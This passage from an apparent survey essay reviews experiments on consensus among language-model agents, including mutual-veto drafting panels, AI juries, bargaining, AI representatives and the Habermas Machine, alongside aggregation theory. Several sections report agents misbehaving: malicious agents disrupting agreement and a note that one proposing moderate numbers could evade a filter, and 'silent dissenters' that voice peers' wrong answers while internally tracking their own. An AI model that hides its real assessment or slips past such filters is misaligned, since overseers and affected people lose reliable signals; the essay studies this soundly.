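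Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of Qwen3 models a very easy task. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a preference for any particular number. In each round, every agent announced a number with a reason, read the others' announcements and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

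With no malicious agents, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended with all agents on the same valid number. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8 percent. Groups of four succeeded 46.6 percent of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3 percent. Most failures were timeouts. Warning the larger model that some agents might be malicious cut its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, even though every agent was honest.

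These groups had no draft in force. Under mutual veto, a panel of indifferent agents would stop immediately at the first number proposed, because no amendment would make anyone better off. The experiment doesn't show that a drafting loop would stall. It is more relevant to loops where the agents decide when they have finished, since many groups failed to converge or to vote for stopping within 50 rounds. Requiring a unanimous vote would not make stopping any easier. A designer can avoid the problem by having a program count failed amendments to decide when to stop.

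Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared a similar game with a classical result about computer networks. The result is that if every agent can message every other, some method lets the honest agents agree as long as fewer than a third of the group are malicious. Fifteen honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, did much worse. In ten trials of each setting, they agreed seven times with no malicious agents and once with two. With six malicious agents, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

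The honest agents agreed in almost every trial when a simple filter removed the highest few and lowest few of the others' numbers before each agent saw them. The filter helped even when no agent was malicious, raising the success rate from six trials in ten to all ten. However, the malicious agents had instructions to push towards the extremes, and Anand and Pappas note that one proposing moderate numbers could evade the filter.

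Mutual veto does the opposite and gives the most extreme reviewer the most influence. On the testing panel, dropping the highest and lowest ideals would leave only B's 8 weeks and ignore C's worry about rare failures. Filtering out extremes makes sense when outliers are probably malicious or confused, but it defeats the purpose of a veto meant to protect a lone objector.

### Panels that disagree

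In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents each chose red or blue, and in most games half preferred each colour. If all 36 chose the same colour within 50 rounds, those that preferred it earned £0.20 each and the rest earned £0.15 each. Otherwise, no agent earned anything. Agents could see only the choices of their neighbours in a network.

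Six open-weight models, all from 2024, reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 percent. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, a much newer model, did so in 129 of 180, or 72 percent. These totals understate the gap between the models, because ChatGPT played only under six conditions, in which agents could message either their neighbours or no one. Under those conditions, the open-weight models succeeded in 2 of 1,080 games. Groups of people in similar experiments succeeded between 18 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the conditions.

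Model size doesn't explain the differences. When agents could message the whole network, Qwen 2.5 3B reached consensus in all 30 games and the 72B version in none. The larger version kept its preferred colour unless almost all its neighbours chose the other. ChatGPT switched more readily and passed on information about other parts of the network to its neighbours. But it failed to reach consensus in all 30 games when the network consisted of small, tight groups and agents couldn't send messages. Each group could then settle on its own colour, and agents that followed their neighbours would keep it.

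The game required unanimity, but the agents could not put a single colour to a vote. Either colour would have given every agent more than the default of nothing, so a truthful panel with a mutual veto would accept whichever colour somebody proposed first. A shared draft would therefore remove much of the difficulty these agents had.

A mutual veto wouldn't help if the members didn't change their minds. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), twelve agents re-enacted the jury of the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The verdict had to be unanimous, and deliberation ended if nobody changed sides in three successive votes. Seventeen of 18 juries hung. Juries of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged about one change of vote per trial whatever their instructions. Juries of Llama-4-Scout averaged two changes, and six when instructed to keep an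 open mind.

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, but a comparison of two models that differ in many ways can't establish this. The instructions also gave each juror a character with listed biases and, in two thirds of the trials, an opening vote, so an agent that refused to change its position may have been following its instructions. A drafting panel may have the same problem if each agent's instructions tell it to defend one interest.

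Bargaining between models can go much more smoothly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models with private information bargained over supply contracts, and those that exchanged structured offers reached agreement 96.4 percent of the time. The flagship models took 3.2 rounds and were 98.3 percent efficient, while the baseline models took 2.8 rounds and were 87.7 percent efficient.

### Agreement and deference

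Agreement among agents may not last. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which two of three agents answer 17 to a mathematics problem and the third gives the correct answer, 13. After they exchange reasons, one of the two switches to 13, which becomes the majority answer. A system that stopped at the first majority would have given the wrong answer. Requiring unanimity would have prevented this error, but only because one agent was right from the start.

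Panels take more rounds to converge on harder problems. Panels of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 took an average of 2.0 rounds on school mathematics and 4.1 on competition problems. A fixed limit of three rounds would waste effort on the easy problems and cut off many of the hard ones.

On the competition problems, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 3 to 54 percent after the exchange, probably because it adopted many answers from stronger peers. Adopting peers' answers is useful when the peers are right.

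In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested what happens when the peers are wrong. Their questions had an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. Ni and Zou kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, and had three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer.

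| Model | Switched, own earlier answer visible | Switched, own earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity as they answered, using the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates this activity into words the model is close to producing. They measured how often the intermediate step behind an agent's original answer ranked among the top 100 candidates, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. For agents that had switched to their peers' answer, the difference ranged from 0.25 to 0.43 across models when the earlier answer was hidden. Some agents therefore stated their peers' answer while still working out a step towards their own.

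In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening that step made the original answer the most likely one again in 41 and 19 percent of cases, compared with 8 and 9 percent when an unrelated name was strengthened. It had no effect in the other two models. Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters, but they point out that representing a step isn't the same as believing the answer. In free debates, counting votes by reading the models' internal activity was generally no more accurate than counting their stated answers.

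A silent dissenter weakens mutual veto because it accepts an amendment that it would have blocked on its own. Like the safety panels that flagged harmless items under peer pressure, these agents faced several peers who all said the same thing. A single peer changed at most 10 percent of answers. Reminding a reviewer of its earlier verdict seems an easy precaution, and it made a large difference for Qwen3.5-4B. But Llama switched more often when it could see its earlier answer, so designers need to test the model they plan to use.

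### Whether agreement improves answers

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied only the decision rule. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, discussed questions from six standard tests. Under the consensus rules, they revised an answer until enough of them agreed with it. This resembles a drafting loop that stops when everyone approves, rather than one that stops when no acceptable amendment remains. Under the voting rules, they discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on several answers.

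The table shows scores out of 100. The second column is for one copy reasoning step by step on its own.

| Test | One model alone | Simple vote | Majority consensus | Supermajority consensus | Unanimous consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.3 | 30.7 | 30.0 |
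| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.2 | 43.1 | 44.4 | 43.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 55.2 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 28.2 |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made almost no difference. Kaesberg and colleagues define a majority as more than 50 percent and a supermajority as more than 66 percent, so in a panel of three, both require two agents to agree. The majority and supermajority columns should therefore match, yet they differ by up to 3.5 points, which may be noise. The unanimity column never differs from either by that much.

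The threshold probably mattered so little because the agents agreed easily and would rarely have used a veto. They reached consensus after 1.42 rounds on average, and often improved the first agent's answer instead of offering their own.

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions, where it scored 2.8 points higher on average than voting, and voting for reasoning, where it scored 13.2 points higher than consensus. But two thirds of the advantage in reasoning comes from the murder mysteries, and without them it falls to about 6.7 points. The small model failed to follow the instructions for the murder mysteries when it worked alone or under the consensus rules. Llama 3 70B followed them and showed no such gap between voting and consensus.

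The reading test is more informative about vetoes, because some of its questions have no answer in the text. Voting did better overall, but consensus did better on the unanswerable questions, and stricter consensus did better still. This is to be expected, since a demanding rule helps when the right decision is to leave something alone and hurts when the group needs to commit.

On StrategyQA, accuracy drifted slightly downwards as the number of discussion rounds before a vote rose from one to nine, although it jumped at ten. Agents that could see the whole discussion were also less likely to challenge its result. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent wrote an answer before reading the others'. Under the voting rules, the gain was 7.4 points when agents then saw only each other's answers and exchanged no messages. This is another reason to collect drafts and verdicts separately before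 any discussion.

Discussion may help stronger models more. In *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation*, Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues (2025) required unanimity and declared a deliberation hung if the agents didn't converge within a set number of turns. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from round to round, while that of Llama 2 13B levelled off or fell. The models belong to different generations, so size may not explain the difference.

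Reviewers in a drafting loop need to find faults more than they need to choose answers. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) compared ways of combining the errors that six panels of models found in chains of reasoning. Majority voting caught only 38 to 63 percent of the errors, because reviewers seldom flagged exactly the same step. Accepting every error that any reviewer flagged, much as a veto does, captured most of the benefit of having several reviewers. Discussion did better than this in four panels and worse in two, but it also removed duplicates and contradictions, which would matter to a proposer repairing a draft. A reviewer's objection can also turn a good decision into a bad one. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) found that the rate at which this happens varies substantially between models.

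### Agents that write their own rules

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) gave six copies of GPT-OSS-120B a blank constitution that governed their behaviour and that they could amend. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and all six voted immediately, without discussion. A simple majority passed an amendment. For comparison, an evolutionary search wrote constitutions in advance by repeatedly changing the rules and keeping versions that scored well in simulations.

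The score rewards productivity and survival and penalises conflict, and it can't rise much above 0.6. In the public goods game, agents put tokens into a pool, which the game multiplied and shared out equally. The last row shows the same game with a multiplier of 0.75, so every contribution reduces the group's total.

| Setting | No constitution | Agents' amendments | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
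| Gathering resources on a grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The search did best on the grid and in the original public goods game, partly because it optimised the score used in the comparison. Its constitution for the public goods game required agents to contribute all ten tokens every round, and they kept doing so when contributing had become harmful. The agents' own amendments did better in that case because the agents could see the conditions they were playing under.

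The search also produced a rule telling agents to pay a token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum. None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed this. Most adopted penalties that needed an authority to enforce them, which the simulation lacked. Niranjani and colleagues think the missing punishment rule explains much of the difference in scores. But their records show no spending on punishment in any public goods run, even under the evolved constitution. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make agents contribute, or they may have just obeyed the instruction to do so.

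The experiment doesn't test a veto, which might have changed the results considerably. An agent that expected to fall short of a proposed minimum contribution could have blocked it, leaving the constitution without a rule on that point.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) looked more closely at why agents reject amendments. Five agents shared a fishery, wrote laws as short programs and passed them by majority vote. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the agents passed 531 of 2,171 proposals. Self-government raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent when fish were plentiful, but only from 0 to 2.5 percent when the lake couldn't feed all five agents.

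In those harsher conditions, agents often proposed laws that would expel one member to save the rest, but rejected the laws when they voted. Across all conditions, laws passed only 1.6 percent of the time when the preview shown to voters named the member who would be expelled. Rehm then put one such law to voters repeatedly, changing only how it worked and what they saw. Voters approved it on 8 percent of ballots when it named a victim immediately and on 55 percent when it postponed the expulsion until a future crisis. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap.

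Under mutual veto, a member named in an expulsion law could block it alone. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own bills 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent for expulsion and 3 percent when it named Qwen itself. An expulsion law with a delayed effect is more dangerous, because the agent it will expel may not realise this in time to veto it. A party to a contract could likewise overlook the effect of a clause that applies only under certain conditions, so reviewers should see what an amendment would do in several possible scenarios.

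Studies of ordinary drafting, such as the simulations by Briman and colleagues, have so far used rules other than mutual veto. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025), agents propose paragraphs for a shared document and vote on one another's suggestions. The paper's simulations suggest that the text can settle quickly and give the group high total satisfaction. But the total can be high even when one member is worse off, which mutual veto would not allow.

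### Three agents with a real veto

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) is the closest test of mutual veto among language models. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group, with instructions to get it the best payoff. One agent publicly requested a plan from a menu of four. Another, the proposer, then chose a single plan to put to the vote. If any agent voted no, every group received a fallback payoff.

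The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting agent's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group the most points. The requesting agent vetoed it, so all three groups got the fallback. With the other compromise, the proposer could have had 57 points instead of 41.

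The voters behaved as the stopping theorem requires. In the main experiment, they passed all 37 offers that benefited every group. In each of the other 83 cases, the agent whose group would have lost points voted no. The proposers did poorly, offering a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games, even though their instructions reminded them that an offer needed all three votes. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have found one in about 30 games.

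When Ali also showed the proposers how many groups would gain from each plan, they offered a mutually beneficial plan in 31 of 60 games. This was a large improvement, but only to about the level of chance.

A drafting loop would give the other agents a turn to propose. In all 60 games, the agent that stood to lose had requested a plan that benefited everyone, and the voters would probably have passed it. Ali didn't test this, and an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1 suggests that more turns don't always help. In that experiment, the two agents that didn't control the final offer could make counteroffers. In the 12 games with conflicting interests, each menu of eight plans contained one that benefited everyone, but under unanimity none of the 24 counteroffers was for that plan.

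The same experiment compared unanimity with majority rule. GPT-4.1 played each of the 12 games twice under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. When the groups' interests were aligned, every offer passed under both rules. Across all 18 games, unanimity raised the payoff of the worst-off group by 5.1 points on a 100-point scale, so on average that group gained more from the protection than it lost to gridlock.

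The voters' task was easier than reviewing prose. They saw their own group's payoff under the offer next to its fallback payoff, so they only had to compare two numbers. A reviewer reading a new contract clause has to work out for itself whether the clause does harm.

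## When agreement among agents serves the people affected

A clause can also harm people who have no reviewer on the panel. The testing panel may consist of agents that review speed, cost and safety, while the tool it releases affects thousands of users. Here, a decision is aligned if it is good by the standard of the people it affects. Reviewers can agree on a decision that isn't aligned. A single reviewer can also block an aligned decision.

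*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that a system affecting only some people should probably answer to the will of those people, and a system affecting everyone to the will of humanity. The paper notes that combining many people's wishes into one decision requires a rule, but it doesn't take a position on which rule is right. Suppose the people affected have chosen a rule, and let V(x) be the utility it gives to draft x.

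### A condition that rules out harm

No accepted amendment can harm the people if their utility is a weighted sum of the reviewers' utilities,

V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

and no weight w is negative. Truthful reviewers let the draft change from x to y only if none of them loses, so every difference uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x) is zero or more. The people's gain is

V(y) − V(x) = w₁[u₁(y) − u₁(x)] + … + wₙ[uₙ(y) − uₙ(x)],

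and no term in this sum is negative. If a reviewer with a positive weight gains, the people gain too. Nobody has to know the weights for this to work.

The condition has a simple geometric form if utilities are quadratic, meaning that they fall with the square of the distance from an ideal point. It then holds whenever the people's ideal lies in the convex hull of the reviewers' ideals, which on the testing panel is the range from 4 to 14 weeks. If the people want 7 weeks, for example, weights of one quarter for A and three quarters for B are enough:

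¼(x − 4)² + ¾(x − 8)² = (x − 7)² + 3.

The left side is the weighted average of A's and B's losses, and the right side is the people's loss plus a constant. In general, any weights work if they make the weighted average of the reviewers' ideals equal the people's ideal. Squaring a distance doesn't change which of two drafts is closer, so the result also holds for reviewers that judge by plain distance, as long as the outcome of each amendment is certain.

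Tsebelis's absorption rule rests on this geometry. People whose ideal lies among the reviewers' ideals would never need to use a veto if they had one.

The people affected may still end up with a poor decision. The panel starts with a draft of 16 weeks, moves to somewhere between 12 and 14, and then stalls because C refuses to go further. The draft was 9 weeks from those people's ideal, and the final decision is still 5 to 7 weeks from it.

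### Unanimous moves in the wrong direction

Now suppose the people affected want 18 weeks, perhaps because they would be harmed by a rare failure that all three reviewers underrate. Starting from a draft of 16 weeks, the reviewers again agree on between 12 and 14. The draft goes from 2 weeks short of what the people want to between 4 and 6 weeks short, even though every reviewer judged truthfully and the result is Pareto optimal for the panel.

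| First draft | Possible results | Distance from the people's ideal if they want 7 | Distance if they want 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 to 14 | 9 before, 5 to 7 after | 2 before, 4 to 6 after |
| 10 | 10 | 3 before and after | 8 before and after |
| 1 | 4 to 7 | 6 before, 0 to 3 after | 17 before, 11 to 14 after |

The last row shows that the reviewers can help people whose ideal lies outside the reviewers' range. When the draft starts at 1 week, everyone wants more testing, so the panel moves towards 18 until A stops it. Whether such people gain or lose depends on where the draft starts.

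A result about linear inequalities, Farkas's lemma, extends this to drafts with many issues. Let g be the people's gradient at the current draft and g₁ to gₙ the reviewers' gradients. Exactly one of two things is true:

- The people's gradient is a sum w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ with no negative weights.
- There is a direction d in which gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every reviewer and g · d < 0.

Mathematicians call the set of all such sums the cone of the reviewers' gradients. If the people's gradient lies outside this cone, some small change harms the people without harming any reviewer to first order.

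A reviewer might still veto that change, because if its utility has zero slope in direction d, curvature could turn the change into a slight loss. But if the draft isn't Pareto stationary, there is also a direction e in which every reviewer gains. Adding a little of e to d gives a direction in which all the reviewers strictly gain and the people still lose, and a small enough amendment in that direction will pass. So a small change that strictly benefits all the reviewers to first order while harming the people exists exactly when the draft isn't Pareto stationary and the people's gradient lies outside the cone.

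The earlier swap of one week of testing for 1.6 more weeks of monitoring benefits all three reviewers but can leave the people affected worse off. Suppose these people want more of both, as C does, but value a week of monitoring half as much as a week of testing, because monitoring finds a fault after it has hurt someone. Measured in weeks of testing, they lose 1 and gain 0.8, so they end up 0.2 worse off. If they valued both equally, their gradient would match C's and they would gain 0.6.

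C doesn't have these people's priorities, though it may well be called the safety reviewer. The gap is wider when the people care about something that no reviewer does. If blind users need a screen-reader mode and nobody on the panel values it, an amendment that drops the mode to save a day will pass unanimously. Adding more reviewers who don't value the mode wouldn't help, but adding one that shared the affected people's utility would, since it would veto every change that harmed them. On the testing panel, a reviewer with an ideal of 18 would keep the draft at 16.

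### Harsanyi's theorem

If the outcome of each amendment is certain, any V that never falls when a reviewer's utility rises protects the people. V could be a weighted sum, for example, or the utility of the worst-off reviewer. The aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 explains why the weighted sum becomes special once outcomes are uncertain.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people choosing between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of the lotteries and the ranking of what is better overall both obey the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and that it is better overall if it is also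 better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking orders the lotteries by the sum of the individuals' utilities, each measured on a suitable scale.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, but others later gave sound proofs. One way to prove the theorem is with Farkas's lemma. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, the lemma applies to whole utility functions instead of only to their slopes at one draft. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses the lemma this way to show that, under a similar condition, a group's utility lies in the cone of its members' utilities.

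A draft can easily contain a lottery. Suppose the people affected want 7 weeks, the draft sets 7, and everyone's loss is the distance from their ideal. An amendment changes the text to "six weeks, or eight if the laboratory is busy", with each equally likely. The average distance stays at 3 weeks for A, 1 for B and 7 for C, so all three reviewers are indifferent, but it rises from 0 to 1 for the people affected. Any trivial benefit to one reviewer would then get the amendment accepted. If loss were the squared distance, each reviewer's loss would rise by 1 and all three would veto the amendment.

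Philosophers and economists dispute the theorem's assumptions. Some doubt that the overall ranking should follow expected utility. If two patients need the same kidney, tossing a coin may seem fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but the coin toss has no higher expected utility.

Another doubt matters more for a panel of agents. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. Suppose the utility of the people affected is the sum of two reviewers' utilities, and an amendment is in effect a bet between the reviewers on whether a new test tool will work. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 2. One reviewer is 80 percent sure that the tool will work and the other is 80 percent sure that it won't, so each expects to gain 0.4 and accepts. But the people affected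 lose 1 whether or not the tool works. The reviewers should therefore settle the factual question, or at least share their evidence, before they vote.

The longest dispute is over what the sum means. Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem's utilities describe choices between lotteries and needn't measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* by starting with an observer who already adds up people's well-being. They prove that if this observer's ranking extends to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions, the well-being numbers must also be the ones that describe choices between lotteries. Greaves argues that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi didn't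 overlook one.

A drafting loop can mostly ignore this last dispute, because a veto depends only on which option a reviewer prefers. The more important difference is that Harsanyi's individuals are the people whose good is at stake, so a change that is good for each of them is plausibly good overall. When AI reviewers judge a change that affects other people, the designer has to check whether their approval matches what is good for those people.

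### Safe and unsafe inaction

Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the people affected will be no worse off than under the first draft. A veto on harmful changes therefore protects them only to the extent that whatever stays in force is safe for them. Delay harms few people when reviewers are arguing about an unreleased tool, although its future users have to wait, but it does harm every day when criminals are already using an unpatched security hole.

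A rule requiring unanimity can be safe or dangerous depending on what happens when the agents don't all agree. Suppose agents control the spillway of a dam during heavy rain. If the gate stays shut unless all of them agree to open it, one mistaken agent can cause the dam to overflow. If the gate instead opens at a certain water level unless all of them agree to keep it shut, one mistaken agent can cause only an unnecessary release of water. Either default can do harm, since people may live downstream, but the designer can choose the one that does less damage.

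In the earlier example of reviewers with independent errors, replacing one reviewer with five stops about 30 more of every 100 bad amendments but also blocks about 18 more of every 100 good ones. By this rough estimate, if good and bad amendments are equally common, the extra vetoes are worthwhile only if passing a bad amendment is at least 0.6 times as bad as blocking a good one. That is probably true for a new feature. For an urgent repair, blocking a good amendment might be ten times as bad as passing a bad one, and the extra vetoes would then do far more harm than good.

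### The Habermas Machine

The most reliable way to find out whether an agreed text suits people is to ask them. The best-known experiments that did this used the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

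1. Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank these statements.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings to choose the statements that people see.
5. The people rank these statements and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for them to rank.

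The experiments stopped after one round of criticism. They involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements won more approval than the first ones and gave minority views more than proportional weight.

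No participant had a veto. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs by how many people prefer each, so a revision can win even if one person thinks it is worse than the original. The experiments measured approval of a text, so they don't show whether the participants would have been better off if a government had acted on it.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the statements' popularity, so the accuracy of its predictions matters. Tessler and colleagues warn that the system may predict less accurately for people who use non-standard English or whose groups are rare in its training data. In terms of the alignment condition, the system would then be adding up the wrong utilities. The researchers suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They also expect that seeking approval from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

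*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises two objections to treating agreement as the goal. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Both objections imply that endorsement is too narrow a measure, and that people must also be able to trace and contest how the system has used their contributions. Some people may not want to take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, although they didn't see any of its results.

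### Agents that stand in for people

Later systems replace the people with agents that represent them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* defines a good representative as one that leads the process to an outcome worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached themselves, even if the agent doesn't use the person's words. When agents trained on people's past critiques wrote the critiques for a whole group, the final statements lost little or none of their value, though a model estimated this value and no people confirmed it.

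Such a test applies only to the procedure the agents used. The mediator in this experiment tended to ignore unusual critiques, so representing one person badly made little difference. Under mutual veto, an unusual objection often decides the outcome, so an agent that failed to raise one, or invented one, would do much more damage.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. The agents write possible group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method again picks the winner. Opinions that agents wrote unattended were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (average similarity 0.75 versus 0.65). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unattended opinions opened with the same phrase. The comparison included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, but it suggests that the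 agents were partly expressing the views of the underlying model. If so, a panel of these agents would cover a smaller range of ideals than their users do, and more users would fall outside that range.

The site's users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* suggests that people may not bother when a deliberation has no real consequences. It also acknowledges that predicting someone's preference is far from having a mandate to act on it.

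The site's builders found that agreement became a poor measure once it was the target, because it favoured bland statements that nobody objected to. Low and colleagues tested this on ten deliberations with two language models as judges. One judged the site's winning statements more representative of users than a simple summary in 62 percent of comparisons, and the other in 93 percent. But the statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Asking a model to be specific raised these scores to 3.9 and 2.9, but representativeness fell to 26 percent with the first judge and 87 percent with the second, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. Mutual veto could make the problem worse, because any reviewer that dislikes a specific commitment can block it and keep the vague wording.

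### Agents for Swiss lawmakers

The most detailed test so far is in Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Its agents represented 138 members of the Swiss parliament and were built from the members' votes, speeches and other records between 2003 and 2023. The agents discussed 12 laws that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent's position had to match its lawmaker's recorded vote on the law.

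In each of five rounds, a mediator wrote four short statements for a party, and the party's agents rated how well each one represented them. The mediator adopted the statement with the highest average rating and used the agents' criticisms to write the next four. Gudiño-Rosero grouped the lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered if its agents gave an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. Gudiño-Rosero compared the statements with the party's own press release.

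The table shows the number of laws for which the mediator's statements covered clearly more factions than the press release did. The third column repeats the test with ratings that a language model made from the lawmakers' actual speeches about these laws. The last column gives the correlation between the two kinds of rating for the press releases.

| Party | Better by the agents' ratings | Better by speech-based ratings | Correlation |
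|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

The statements did better than the press releases in most cases by either measure, but the agents' ratings correlate only weakly with the speech-based ones, so the agents' approval is a doubtful guide to the lawmakers' views. For the Centre, the agents' ratings account for only about 6 percent of the variation in the speech-based ratings. The Liberals' results look excellent by one measure and mediocre by the other. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that left-wing speakers say more openly what they want done, but can't rule out bias in the models' training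 data.

The comparison also favors the mediator, because parties write press releases to persuade voters and project unity, and may deliberately leave out internal disagreements. A statement that covers every faction can also hide disagreement by presenting the factions' concerns as a single position. The mediator adopts the statement with the best average, so a lawmaker whose agent dislikes it cannot block it.

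Giving each agent a veto would close that gap only for lawmakers whose agents represent them accurately. It would do less for the Swiss voters affected by the laws, because the experiment represents them only through politicians, whose own views the agents often fail to match.

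## Changes to the rule and what they cost

Drawing the proposer at random makes the order of proposals fairer, and an annealing mediator can lead a panel out of a local optimum. Neither helps when a reviewer keeps refusing for no good reason. Designers can require reasons for a veto, limit the number of vetoes, or change what happens when the reviewers can't agree, but each of these changes gives less protection to a lone reviewer that is right.

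### Vetoes that need a reason

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works by "rough consensus". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that requiring full agreement would let one stubborn person stop the work just by saying no. An IETF working group must therefore answer every objection, but it doesn't have to give in. The chair judges whether the group has really considered the point, and the objector can appeal.

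The number of people on each side hardly matters under this rule. If a hundred participants call a protocol ready and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until somebody answers the five. In another of Resnick's examples, an objector whose argument the group has already answered recruits a hundred people to repeat it. The chair asks them for new information, gets no reply and lets the decision stand. This suits AI agents well, because a designer can easily add copies of a model, and ten copies that raise the same objection count as one objection.

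An objection also stands if whoever raised it gives up. Resnick calls this capitulation and says the group must still address the technical point. A drafting loop could keep a list of open objections and close each one only when somebody has answered it. This would offer some protection against agents abandoning a correct view under peer pressure.

Resnick also rejects "horse-trading", in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because it leaves two problems unsolved. The earlier package deal between testing and monitoring was different, because every reviewer judged the whole package better than the draft. Trading objections is fairly harmless if they concern only the traders' own interests, but if they concern faults in a product, the trade leaves those faults to users who took no part in it.

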